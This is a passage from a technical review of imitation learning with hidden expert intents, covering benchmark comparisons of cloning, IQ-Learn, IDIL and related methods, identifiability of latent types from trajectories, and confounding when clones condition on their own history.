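So the clone's score of exactly −200 in all three runs must have another cause. Most likely, the 50 demonstrations miss some states, and when the clone reaches one of them, it has no way to learn how to get out. IQ-Learn can correct such mistakes because it interacts with the environment during training. A clone that always takes the most probable action could also get stuck moving between two cells, whereas one that sampled its actions would eventually escape.

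Seo and Unhelkar's tests on simulated robots, in the same paper, provide some evidence for this explanation. Most of the demonstrations in these tests came from experts without distinct intents. On the humanoid robot, with five demonstrations, cloning scored 496 against the expert's 5,313, while IQ-Learn scored 5,350 and IDIL 5,370. Cloning failed badly even though there was no hidden intent, and practice in the environment was enough to fix it.

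Measuring what the latent states contribute would require varying them separately from the practice. The scores below are for MultiGoals-3 and OneMover, in that order.

| | No latent states | Latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Cloning: −7.1, −200 | not tested |
| Recordings and practice | IQ-Learn: 6.1, −45.7 | IDIL: 20.6, −45.5 |

The benchmark doesn't include a learner that adds latent states to plain cloning, which is the combination that matters most to someone who has only recordings. Its results therefore don't show whether such a learner would do better than plain cloning.

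### Intent or memory?

IQ-Learn fails on MultiGoals, and the latent states clearly help there. Seo and Unhelkar attribute the failure to conflicting demonstrations, in which experts with different intents move in opposite directions from the same position. IDIL can assign these actions to different intents.

A second explanation is that the state leaves out which landmarks the agent has already visited. The reward depends on this, so the occupancy theorem doesn't apply. If the state included a flag for whether each landmark had been visited, the theorem would apply again, and an averaged policy that doesn't model intent could in principle earn as much as the expert. A policy whose only input is the agent's position can't take into account whether the agent has already been to the nearest landmark. IDIL can do somewhat better because its latent state carries over between steps and so works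 as a small memory.

IDIL's memory is very small, though. When IDIL reaches a landmark, it has only its current location and the landmark it was heading for, which are the same place. This is enough with two landmarks, because the other one must be next, but with three it has no record of which of the other two it came from.

Suppose that IDIL learns the experts' average choice at each landmark, which is to go to any of the others with equal probability. If it has visited $k$ of $n$ landmarks, its next trip leads to a new one with probability $(n-k)/(n-1)$. The expected number of trips needed to visit them all is then

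$$1 + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{n-1}{n-k}.$$

| Landmarks | Trips the expert makes | Expected trips with this memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.3 |

This roughly fits the scores. IDIL does as well as the expert with two landmarks and nearly as well with three, but much worse with four and five. The exception is that IDIL comes closer to the expert with five landmarks than with four. A learner could also avoid the wasted trips by following a fixed circuit of the landmarks, but it would then lose most of the variety in the experts' routes.

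Memory explains only part of the shortfall. The unlabelled version of IDIL must also have had trouble finding the right intents, because labelling a fifth of the demonstrations raised IDIL's score with four landmarks from 13.6 to 24.6 without giving the model any more memory. Running IQ-Learn with the visited landmarks added to the state would show how much of IDIL's lead comes from representing intent, but the benchmark doesn't include this test.

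### A good score does not require the right intents

Seo and Unhelkar also measured the share of time steps in the test demonstrations at which each model correctly inferred the expert's intent. IDIL-J in the table below is a variant of IDIL that learns the action and the next intent as one combined choice.

| Task | Guessing | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoals-3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
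| MultiGoals-5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| OneMover | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Movers | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

On OneMover, IDIL infers the wrong intent in more than a third of the steps, yet it moves the boxes as efficiently as the expert. IQ-Learn does equally well on this task without modelling intents, so a high score there is no evidence that a model has separated the expert's behaviours. On MultiGoals-3, by contrast, IDIL-J identified the correct intent about twice as often as guessing would, but scored only −3.3.

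All three models in the table were trained with labels for 20% of the demonstrations. Seo and Unhelkar needed the labels to match the learned intents to the real ones. There are no such figures for models trained without labels, which are the more interesting case.

Labels aren't strictly necessary for this. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses a 5-by-5 gridworld in which a simulated expert has a 30% chance of switching to another policy each time it hits a barrier. The true intentions are needed only for the evaluation, which matches each inferred intention to the true one it fits best and then measures how well each learned policy performs under the corresponding true reward.

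Recordings of real behaviour may have no true intents to compare with the model's. Sheng and colleagues also applied their recurrent model to mice in a labyrinth and to BridgeData V2, a large set of robot manipulation recordings. It predicted held-out actions better than the alternatives, and the intents it found lasted for coherent stretches and were easy to name. This is encouraging, but a model can predict well using intents that don't match anything the mouse was trying to do.

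### Latent states that did not help

Option-GAIL has latent states and trains in the environment, but it scored lower than cloning on every version of MultiGoals and no higher on the two box-moving tasks. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that on the box-moving tasks, its second network did poorly with the long binary vector that encodes each state.

That can't be the full explanation. IQ-Learn received states in the same encoding and did well, so the encoding would have to be a problem only for adversarial training. Option-GAIL also failed on MultiGoals, where the state is just two numbers. Seo and Unhelkar's more general complaint, that adversarial training is unstable, fits both kinds of task.

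IDIL-J is closer to IDIL. It has the same latent states, infers them in the same way and also uses IQ-Learn, but it scored −91 on OneMover, where IDIL scored −45.5, so two learners with the same model of the expert can perform very differently. IDIL-J's combined choice needs an extra optimisation step, which relies on an approximation when actions are discrete, and Seo and Unhelkar think this hurts its performance.

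### Teams, and an offline latent-state model

In 2025 Seo and Unhelkar extended IDIL to teams with a method called DTIL (Deep Team Imitation Learner). Each team member sees only its surroundings and has its own latent state, which in this study is the subtask it is working on. The study included a latent-state model that learns from recordings alone, so the study partly fills the empty cell.

In Multi-Jobs, two workers share two or three workplaces in a 10-by-10 area, and each can see only two units around it. If both go to the same workplace, they distract each other and neither gets anything done. Movers now has two agents that must carry each box together, and in Flood two agents rescue people from four disaster sites. Scripted teams produced the demonstrations, 50 for training and 100 for testing on each task.

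BTIL, their earlier method, is the only one that uses recordings alone. "Separate IQ-Learn" trains each team member separately, without latent states.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | BTIL | Separate IQ-Learn | DTIL | DTIL, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Jobs-2 | 24.1 | 9.6 | – | 14.7 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Multi-Jobs-3 | 28.7 | 11.8 | – | 27.8 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| Movers | −99 | −150 | −150 | −107 | −108 | −99 |
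| Flood | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

On Movers, BTIL identified the two agents' subtasks correctly in 90% and 91% of time steps, compared with 78% for DTIL. But its policy scored −150 in every run, the same as behavioural cloning.

The two results are compatible because they come from different states. Recognition uses demonstrations by experts, who visit much the same states as the experts in the training data. When BTIL acts, its mistakes lead it to other states, and Seo and Unhelkar attribute its poor performance to these compounding errors. Even if the learner separates the behaviours correctly, it has no examples of what to do in states that none of the experts visited.

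BTIL generalises especially poorly because it stores its policy as a table. In Movers, each agent has about a million possible observations, and the table treats them all as unrelated, so BTIL can't apply what it learned from one to a nearly identical one. A neural network could, so a latent-state network trained by behavioural cloning might have done better than BTIL, but this comparison is still missing.

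DTIL's results repeat the pattern seen on OneMover. Without labels, it did about as well as separate IQ-Learn on three of the four tasks. On Multi-Jobs-2 it was ahead by 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 5.9. Seo and Unhelkar suspect that the tasks are simple enough that a learner without subtasks can extract one good way of working and stick to it. Labels raised DTIL's score on Multi-Jobs-2 by almost 5 points, and a learner without latent states cannot use them.

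They also tested two StarCraft battles with five units on each side, and attributed an improvement to the latent states. DTIL earned a reward of 9.9 in one battle and 8.2 in the other, against 8.4 and 7.8 for separate IQ-Learn. But both methods won 47% of the time in both battles, and the demonstrations came from a trained policy that had no subtasks. The results are therefore weak evidence that latent states help, and they don't show that DTIL can recover hidden behaviours.

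### Adding a latent state to plain cloning

An older paper, *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (Morton and Kochenderfer, 2017), did make the direct comparison, with neural networks throughout. Its simulation has 33 cars on an oval track, each with one of four driving styles. Passive drivers aim for 10 metres per second, tailgaters for 15, and speeders and aggressive drivers for 30. Tailgaters and aggressive drivers follow the car in front closely, while passive drivers and speeders keep their distance. Each driver's style stays the same for the whole episode, and the learner isn't given the styles or the number of them.

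In Morton and Kochenderfer's model, a network summarises a stretch of driving in two numbers, and a policy receives those numbers along with the current state. They compared it with a plain clone, a recurrent clone that is first given five seconds of earlier driving, and a clone that receives the true style. The table gives the divergence between the simulated and real distributions of three quantities, so lower is better. The last, inverse time to collision, is high when a car is closing quickly on the one ahead.

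| Learner | Acceleration | Speed | Inverse time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 0.408 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent clone | 0.201 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Clone with latent state | 0.235 | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| Clone given the true style | 0.227 | 0.017 | 0.013 |

The clone with the latent state reproduced the drivers' accelerations almost as well as if it had known their styles. It did slightly worse than the plain clone on the other two measures, although all the values on those measures were low. The recurrent clone, which has no explicit latent state, did just as well on acceleration.

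The latent state also reduced the error in predicting a particular car's speed, especially several seconds ahead. However, the comparison favoured the latent-state model. As Morton and Kochenderfer describe the test, their model first received all the states and actions of the trajectory it then had to reproduce, whereas the recurrent clone received only what came before. The result shows that knowing a driver's style helps, but not that the model could have inferred the style from the earlier data alone.

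The clearest success came from setting the latent state by hand. Cars that started at about 20 metres per second with an empty road ahead settled near 10, 15 or 30 within five seconds, depending on the setting. Behind a slower car, cars on the aggressive setting followed much more closely than cars on the speeder setting. So the model had learned separate behaviours from unlabelled data, and a user could choose between them.

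The latent state did not fix drift. All of these learners were trained by behavioural cloning, and Morton and Kochenderfer tested them only on straight sections, with steering switched off, because a cloned policy that left the road could respond with extreme actions. They considered the policies unsuitable for simulating real driving and planned to combine them with a method that learns by acting in the environment. IDIL and DTIL later took that approach, and BTIL's failure on Movers suggests that offline latent-state models still drift.

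### When the hidden context is a matter of degree

Many hidden contexts, such as driving style, vary continuously. In *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations*, Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues (2025) asked whether a learner can discover a continuous scale of behaviour from a few demonstrations and then produce behaviours at points on it that no expert demonstrated. A model with a finite set of intents can't do this, because it can reproduce only the behaviours found in the data.

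The experiments used three simulated tasks. A two-legged robot runs at 1 to 5 metres per second, a car overtakes another after changing lanes at a distance of 11 to 40 metres, and a robot arm puts an object down somewhere along a 64-centimetre line. Each range was divided into five intervals, and the learner received five demonstrations per training interval. In the interpolation test, the learner trained on the first, third and fifth intervals and had to produce behaviour in the second and fourth. In the extrapolation test, it trained on the second and fourth and had to produce behaviour in the first and fifth.

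They started from InfoGAIL, a version of GAIL with a latent code. InfoGAIL rewards the policy when another network can infer the code from its behaviour, so that different codes lead to different behaviours. But these differences may be unrelated to the task. In a simple maze, strengthening this reward made the agent wander off in various directions instead of reaching the goal by various routes.

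Their own method, Guided Strategy Discovery, estimates from the demonstrations which states and actions matter for the task, and lets the code change only there. To test it, they sampled up to 50 random codes, ran the policy with each, and measured how close the best run came to the target. The table shows the average error in the extrapolation test with 50 codes. The second column gives the approximate distance from the target to the nearest demonstrations, which is the error of a learner that could only repeat them.

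| Hidden context | Nearest demonstrations | InfoGAIL | Best other variant | Guided Strategy Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed (m/s) | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Distance at lane change (m) | 7.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Position of object (m) | 0.16 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

The method went well beyond the demonstrations in the driving and placement tasks, but only about halfway to the target in the running task, perhaps because the robot needs a different gait at each speed. Sreeramdass and colleagues report that it reduced error by an average of 18.3% in interpolation and 24.6% in extrapolation, compared with the next best method. Most of that average reduction comes from the driving task, where the error fell by about half. One of the simpler variants was slightly better at interpolating between running speeds.

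The test measures whether some code produces the wanted behaviour, which is useful if a person can try several codes and pick one. It doesn't measure whether the learner could pick the right code itself. The researchers also tuned every method on the test targets, so the reported errors are probably somewhat too low for all of them.

They then compared their method with five that learn only from recordings, including plain cloning and cloning with a latent code. With 10 or 15 demonstrations, none of the five matched it in extrapolation on any task. In interpolation, three of them recovered the lane-change distances about as well as it did, but the two kinds of cloning did not. The latent code describes a single action in a given state rather than a whole episode, so cloning with it isn't quite the latent-state cloning that the IDIL benchmark lacks.

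In a test with human data, an expert guided a real robot arm through ten table-tennis strokes (five pushes and five lobs). Each method then trained a policy in a simulator, where Guided Strategy Discovery returned the ball more reliably and to a wider range of heights than the InfoGAIL variants.

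## When do the data determine the hidden states?

A latent-state model can recover the wrong types because its training stopped at a poor solution or because it had too few demonstrations. It can also fail because two different accounts of the experts predict exactly the same distribution of recordings, which no algorithm can fix. Hidden types are identifiable if the distribution of the recorded data determines each type's policy and share, apart from which type gets which name. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) points out that identifiability concerns unlimited data, and that no method can consistently estimate parameters that are not identifiable.

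### A single fork

Suppose the record contains only the first fork of the corridor, and half the experts turn left. A single type that tosses a fair coin would produce this record. So would two equally common types, one that always turns left and one that always turns right, or types A and B with their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. More generally, if a share $w$ of the experts turns left with probability $p$ and the rest with probability $q$, the record determines only

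$$wp + (1-w)q = 0.5.$$

This is one equation with three unknowns. A million more experts would make the 0.5 more precise without ruling out any of these explanations.

Ordinary behavioural cloning has this problem at every fork, because shuffling the state-action pairs leaves one such equation per state. Without strong assumptions about the policies, nobody can recover the types from isolated pairs, even with a latent state in the model.

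### What a second and a third fork add

Now keep the first two turns of each expert together and count how often they agree.

| Experts | Both turns go the same way |
|---|---|
| One type, left with probability 0.5 | 50% |
| Two equal types, 0.9 and 0.1 | 82% |
| Two equal types, 1 and 0 | 100% |

All three pools turn left half the time at each fork, but their agreement rates differ. If the learner knows that there are two equally common types, each with its own probability of turning left that is the same at both forks, the agreement rate determines the two probabilities. They average 0.5, so they must be $0.5 + d$ and $0.5 - d$. The turns then agree with probability $0.5 + 2d^2$, so an agreement rate of 82% gives $d = 0.4$.

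The learner usually doesn't know what share of experts is of each type, and then two forks are too few to recover the separate behaviours. Suppose 61% of experts turn left with probability 0.82 at each fork and the other 39% never turn left. As with the mix of types A and B, experts in this pool turn left half the time at each fork and make the same turn at both forks in 82% of runs, so data from two forks can't distinguish the two mixes.

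A third fork can. All three turns go left in 36.5% of runs with types A and B, but in only 33.6% of runs with the other pool. In fact the three forks determine the answer completely, provided there are no more than two types. Write $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ for the probabilities that the first one, two and three turns all go left, which here are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365. Both $p$ and $q$ solve the equation $x^2 = Sx - T$, where $S = p + q$ and $T = pq$. Averaging this equation over the experts, and then doing the same after multiplying it by $x$, gives

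$$m_2 = S m_1 - T, \qquad m_3 = S m_2 - T m_1.$$

The solution is $S = 1$ and $T = 0.09$, so $p$ and $q$ are the roots of $x^2 - x + 0.09 = 0$, which are 0.9 and 0.1. The overall rate of left turns then gives $w = 0.5$.

Solving for $S$ also shows when the calculation is fragile:

$$S = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of the left-turn probability across experts. If the types are similar, this variance is close to zero, so small sampling errors in the frequencies cause large errors in the answer. With types at 0.55 and 0.45, two turns agree in 50.5% of runs, and about 40,000 runs are needed for the extra half a percentage point to be twice its standard error. The types are still identifiable, but few datasets are large enough to tell them apart.

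The calculation also assumes that the turns are independent once the type is known. Experts who always turn towards their current side, but switch sides with probability 0.18 between forks, also make matching turns in 82% of two-fork runs. Over three forks, all their turns match in 67% of runs, compared with 73% under the independence assumption.

### More types and richer choices

The number of forks needed grows with the number of types. With $K$ types, there are $2K-1$ unknowns, made up of $K$ probabilities and $K-1$ shares, because the shares sum to one and the last follows from the others. A run of $n$ identical two-way choices gives $n+1$ frequencies, one for each possible number of left turns from 0 to $n$. These also sum to one, so only $n$ are independent, and $n$ must be at least $2K-1$.

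Counting unknowns shows only that fewer than $2K-1$ choices are not enough. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that $2K-1$ choices are always enough, however many options each choice has, and that some mixtures cannot be identified from $2K-2$. The bound is three forks for two types and nine for five.

The rule assumes that we consider only mixtures of at most $K$ types. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) lists a requirement of $2K$ choices, one more than the rule requires, for ruling out mixtures with any other number of types. In the corridor, for example, suppose 32% of experts always turn left, 32% always turn right, and 36% toss a coin at every fork. Over three forks, this pool produces exactly the same distribution of left turns as types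 A and B. A fourth fork separates them, but only slightly. All four turns are left in 32.81% of runs for types A and B and in 34.25% for the other pool.

Choices with more options carry more information, so fewer choices can be enough. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that if every set of $k$ types has linearly independent action probabilities, so that none is a weighted combination of the others, then $(2K-1)/(k-1)$ choices, rounded up, are enough for $K$ types. With two options, $k$ is 2 and the formula gives the earlier rule of $2K-1$ choices. With three options, $k$ can be 3, and four types then need four choices instead of seven.

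Forks can also differ, with each type having its own probability at each one. This adds unknowns but also data, because the learner can now use the order of the turns. Allman and colleagues show that $2\lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$ different two-way choices are then enough to identify almost any set of $K$ types. For eight types, that is seven different choices, compared with 15 identical ones. Their proof groups the choices into three blocks and applies a 1977 theorem by Kruskal on three-way tables. It needs three blocks because a two-way table never has a unique decomposition into types without further assumptions.

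"Almost all" leaves out a set of exceptional cases that has probability zero if the types' parameters are drawn at random, but a designer can easily build one. If types A and B behaved identically at the third fork, that fork would give no information about which of them was acting, and the learner would have only two forks to tell them apart. Having more independent frequencies than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution either. Allman and colleagues cite an example with three types and four two-way choices, where there are 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many sets of types fit.

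They extend the result to hidden Markov models. With $K$ hidden states, $2K-1$ consecutive observations are enough to determine almost all models, and fewer are enough if each observation has more possible values. For four hidden intents, seven observations of a two-way choice are enough, or three of a four-way choice. These figures assume that the intents' shares stay constant over time and that each observation depends only on the current intent. In the Agent Markov Model, the action also depends on the environment's state, so the figures are only a rough guide.

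Economists face a similar problem when they study repeated decisions by people of different, unrecorded types. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) finds that three periods of data can be enough to recover each type's behaviour when type doesn't affect the dynamics. People must face at least as many different situations as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. If current choices also depend on earlier ones, the result requires six periods.

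### What the demonstrations must contain

All these results need whole trajectories, because the evidence is in which choices occur in the same trajectory. The types must also behave differently in states that more than one type visits. If type A experts worked only in the east wing of a building and type B experts only in the west wing, one policy that depends on position would fit both groups perfectly, and a plain clone would have no averaging problem.

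Each trajectory must be long enough to contain several informative decisions. Three forks may be enough to identify an expert's type, while a thousand steps down a straight corridor reveal nothing about it. It also helps if the expert returns to the same state. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) studies environments where each episode has one of several hidden reward functions. If no state can recur within an episode, the learner never sees two independent rewards for the same action in the same state and context, and in general it can't recover the reward functions.

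Kwon and colleagues show that the learner can still find a nearly optimal policy using any set of hidden contexts that predicts the right distribution of trajectories. The same reasoning applies to copying experts in the three-fork corridor. A learner that fitted the pool of left-turners, right-turners and coin-tossers would reproduce the runs of types A and B exactly, even though it had the types wrong. If the corridor had a fourth fork, the learner's behaviour would differ from the experts'. After three left turns, the true chance of another is 0.90, but this learner would turn left with probability 0.94.

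The learner also needs enough trajectories of each type. In a set of 100 demonstrations, a type that makes up 1% of the experts is missing 37% of the time, and otherwise usually appears only once. This requirement is separate from the one on trajectory length, because a learner can estimate each type's behaviour accurately from many short episodes and still be unsure which type produced any one of them. For example, if two types turn left at each fork with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a learner that knows both values exactly will still assign only 65% of three-fork episodes to the right type.

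### The names of the types, and their number

Even ideal data do not determine how the types are numbered, because all $K!$ numberings of $K$ types fit equally well. The numbering does not matter for reproducing the experts' behaviour, but a user who wants the learner to behave like type A must look at what each learned policy does or label a few trajectories.

The number of types is harder to determine. If the model has too few, at least one of its policies must average over several real types. A model with one type is the plain clone. This error can go unnoticed. If the experts were the left-turners, right-turners and coin-tossers, a two-type model would fit the three-fork data perfectly with types that turn left with probability 0.9 and 0.1, although no actual expert behaves in either way.

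If a model has too many types, it can split one real type into two identical copies. The data determine the copies' combined share, but any division of that share between them fits equally well. With limited data, the copies usually become different as they fit chance differences between trajectories, and the user may mistake this noise for a new behaviour.

Kausik and colleagues suggest estimating the number of types from the data. For each state and action, their method builds a matrix from the next states observed in different trajectories, and the number of large eigenvalues indicates how many types there are. One can also fit models with different numbers of types and compare their likelihoods, with a penalty for extra types. However, Kausik and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that likelihood-based methods can choose the wrong number even with infinite data.

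### Separating types by how the environment responds

The clustering method of Kausik and colleagues has a guarantee for finite data. The guarantee holds if, for any two types, there is some action in some state that both take reasonably often and that leads to a different distribution of next states for each type. Every type's trajectories must also mix, meaning that after a certain number of steps, the mixing time, the current state is almost independent of the starting state.

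If these conditions hold, the method can label every trajectory correctly with high probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about $K^2 S$ trajectories of length $K^{3/2} t_{\text{mix}}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time. The constants are large when the types are similar. In the theorem, halving the difference between two types' transition probabilities multiplies the required number of trajectories by 256 and their required length by 64. Kausik and colleagues say a more careful analysis would lower these figures.

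The gridworld test in which the method beat randomly started expectation-maximisation used an 8-by-8 grid and 1,000 trajectories. In one of the two environments, moves were more likely to end in the worst neighbouring cell. Kausik and colleagues deliberately used the same behaviour policy in both, so the method could not use differences in behaviour to separate the trajectories. The mixing time was about 25 steps, and clustering improved sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long.

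This guarantee is good evidence for cases where the hidden context changes the dynamics, as a van's load does. It doesn't cover a context that is purely the expert's intent, because the environment responds to each action in the same way whatever the expert wants. In the corridor, the difference in response that the guarantee relies on is exactly zero.

The method can still use behaviour in two ways. First, it has an optional term that compares how often trajectories visit each state and take each action there, but the guarantee doesn't cover this term. Second, it also handles Markov chains, which have no actions, so one could delete the actions and treat each type as a chain with its own probabilities of moving between cells. The guarantee would then apply to intent as well, but only if the experts kept returning to the same cells, which they don't do in a corridor they walk through once.

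### Different aims, or different amounts of randomness?

Two experts can behave differently although they want the same thing, because one of them is less consistent. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, model aims and consistency separately. Each trajectory has one of $K$ reward functions and one of $H$ temperatures, and the expert chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

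where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action under the expert's reward function, including a bonus for varied behaviour, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. At a low temperature the expert nearly always takes the best action, and at a high one it often takes others. Suppose turning left is worth one point more than turning right. An expert with a temperature of 0.46 turns left 90% of the time, and one with a temperature of 2.5 only 60% of the time, though both prefer left.

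The data alone can't distinguish an expert with weak preferences from an erratic one, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore give every reward function the same overall size and attribute the remaining differences in consistency to temperature. They also make the rewards average to zero in each state, which removes another way of changing the rewards without changing the behaviour.

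With these conventions, they prove that trajectories of length

$$T \geq 2KH|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

determine the reward functions, the temperatures and the share of each combination, up to renaming. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The numbers $K$ and $H$ need not be known either, if there is an upper limit on their product, which then replaces $KH$ in the formula. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the environment's dynamics, that every state is reachable from every other, that each trajectory keeps one aim and one temperature throughout, and that every combination of aim and temperature occurs. The corridor fails the second condition unless its exit leads back to the entrance.

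Zhu and colleagues tested the method on an 8-by-10 grid with nine actions, using two aims and two temperatures. The theorem requires 639 steps in this case. When trajectories had only 10 steps, increasing their number from 50 to 300 improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped the model classify new trajectories. Longer trajectories, up to 2,000 steps, improved both.

They also compared the method with a model that had the same number of types but a single temperature, so the types could differ only in their aims. The two-part model predicted new trajectories better in every setting. Its typical advantage was at most about 0.002 in log loss per action, which is tiny for one action but makes a 1,000-step trajectory roughly nine times as probable.

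In another test, they chose the numbers of aims and temperatures using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps, both numbers were correct in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting. These figures are a best case because the simulated experts followed the model's own assumptions.

The real data are GPS records of the autumn movements of 79 white storks over 140 bird-years. The model divides the migration route into 7,893 cells and treats each day's movement as one action. The criterion selected four aims and three temperatures. Two of the aims lead southwest, one leads further south, and one keeps the bird in the north. Birds with the more direct southwestward aim were 0.17 years old on average, and those that stayed north were 2.4 years old. The model didn't use the birds' ages, so this difference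 is some evidence that the groups are real.

The theorem does not guarantee that these data determine the hidden states. With twelve combinations and 7,893 cells, it requires 189,431 steps, but the average trajectory has 74. Far fewer steps may be enough, because the requirement is sufficient but not necessary and the reward functions have only five features. The theorem also assumes that all twelve combinations occur, but three of them contain practically no birds.

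The best single-temperature model scored 179 points worse on the criterion than the winning model, which is strong evidence for several temperatures. The number of aims is much less certain, because a model with three aims and three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse.

Behaviour that the model treats as random may also have a cause that is missing from the data. Birds with higher temperatures, meaning more randomness in the model, tended to fly ahead of the others. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that leading storks take irregular paths as they search for rising air, which the birds behind them use. If so, part of the apparent randomness is a sensible response to air currents that the dataset doesn't include.

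### Whether the algorithm reaches the answer

Identifiability means that, given enough data, the best-fitting model is the right one. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that model, and some neural models make no use of their latent state even when it would help. Zhang and Paschalidis studied whether training finds the right model for expectation-maximisation with options, where the latent state changes during the episode. They proved that the estimates converge to a neighbourhood of the true parameters if the initial estimates are close enough.

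Write $\theta^{(n)}$ for the estimate after $n$ rounds and $\theta^*$ for the truth. With high probability,

$$\lVert \theta^{(n)} - \theta^* \rVert \;\leq\; \kappa^n \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert + \frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is less than one, so the effect of the starting error shrinks with every round. The last term is there because the recording is finite, and a long enough recording makes $\Delta$ as small as desired. The fixed-type corridor shows the same pattern with unlimited data, where each later round cut the remaining error to about a sixth of its previous value or less.

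The proof assumes that the learner knows the number of options and the form of the expert's policy, and that it has one very long recording that begins after the expert has settled into its usual pattern. Zhang and Paschalidis also changed the option model slightly. When an option would normally continue, there is a small chance that a randomly drawn option replaces it. This keeps the distant past from affecting the present indefinitely, which simplifies the proof.

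Two further assumptions matter more. The theorem assumes that each update has a single best solution near the truth, so it doesn't prove that the options are identifiable. It also requires $\kappa < 1$, which Zhang and Paschalidis admit is hard to verify for any practical policy.

They illustrated the result with an expert that moves between four states in a row, with one option for heading to the left end and one for heading to the right. Its behaviour has three parameters, whose true values were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the estimates started at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The error, averaged over 50 recordings of each length from 5,000 to 10,000 steps, fell exponentially at first, and longer recordings gave better estimates. After about 300 rounds the error rose slightly because some runs settled on poor solutions. So a close start didn't guarantee success even in this tiny problem, and with real demonstrations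 there is usually no way to tell whether the start is close.

### Knowing who the demonstrators are

Many datasets record who produced each demonstration. If a person's habits stay the same across episodes, we can analyse their episodes together, so two runs through the corridor by the same expert give six related choices instead of three.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) uses demonstrators' identities to address a different kind of missing information, the actions themselves. The dataset contains observations and the name of each demonstrator, but no actions, as in a collection of videos. For example, the videos might show a television whose channel keeps changing. The viewer may be using a remote control, or the set may be broken. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the set is the more likely cause,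 but if the rate depends on the viewer, the viewers must be doing something.

For demonstrator $e$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ is

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a p(o' \mid o, a)\, \pi_e(a \mid o).$$

The actions have the same effects for everyone, and only the policies differ. With a single demonstrator, the single-fork problem returns. Schur's proof uses two equally likely next observations, which could come from two actions that always lead to their usual outcomes or from two that each do so only three quarters of the time.

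Schur proves that data from several demonstrators are enough to recover the actions' effects and each demonstrator's policy, up to renaming the actions. A demonstrator's identity must affect the next observation only through the action. The number of actions must be known, their effects must be distinguishable, and there must be at least as many demonstrators as actions. Among the explanations that fit the data, the method chooses the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out. This is the true explanation if the demonstrators' policies are diverse enough.

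The diversity condition is demanding. It implies that for every action in every state, some demonstrator never takes that action there. With two actions, one demonstrator must always choose the first and another must always choose the second. Types A and B in the corridor don't meet this condition, even if the dataset labels every run with the expert's type. Their actions are reliable, but the experts' choices vary. If the record showed which branch each expert ended up on but not which way it meant to turn, the method would wrongly estimate that each type always chooses the same action and that each action leads to the intended branch only 90% of the time.

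Renaming is also a bigger problem on a grid than in a continuous space. The theorem for finitely many observations applies to each state separately, so the action numbered 1 in one cell may be numbered 2 in the next. Schur shows that the numbering must agree everywhere in a connected space where the actions' effects change smoothly, so a few labelled actions are enough to fix the names. A grid has no such continuity, so the learner would need labels in each cell or an assumption that links the actions across cells. Schur proposes a training objective based on the theorem but doesn't test it.

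## Can the learner infer the context from its own history?

In the corridor, an observer who remembers an expert's first turn can guess the expert's type far better than one who sees only its current position. One remedy for hidden context is therefore to give the clone a memory by training it on the whole episode so far, including past actions. This improves its predictions on recorded episodes, but can make it perform worse when it acts for itself.

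The past actions in a demonstration are evidence about the context because the expert chose them knowing it. When the learner acts on its own, the past actions are ones it chose without that knowledge. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A clone trained on their driving could take its own high speed as a sign that the road isn't icy and keep going fast.

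In latching, the learner repeats its own past action because it treats that action as evidence of what the expert knew. Swamy and colleagues cite reports, the earliest from 2006, of driving systems that latched onto their own steering, braking or acceleration.

### Two posteriors from the same history

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the explanation, building on Ortega and Braun (2010). Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recorded episodes correctly predicts that any box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model picks a box itself, it opens each with probability one half but still predicts a prize with certainty.

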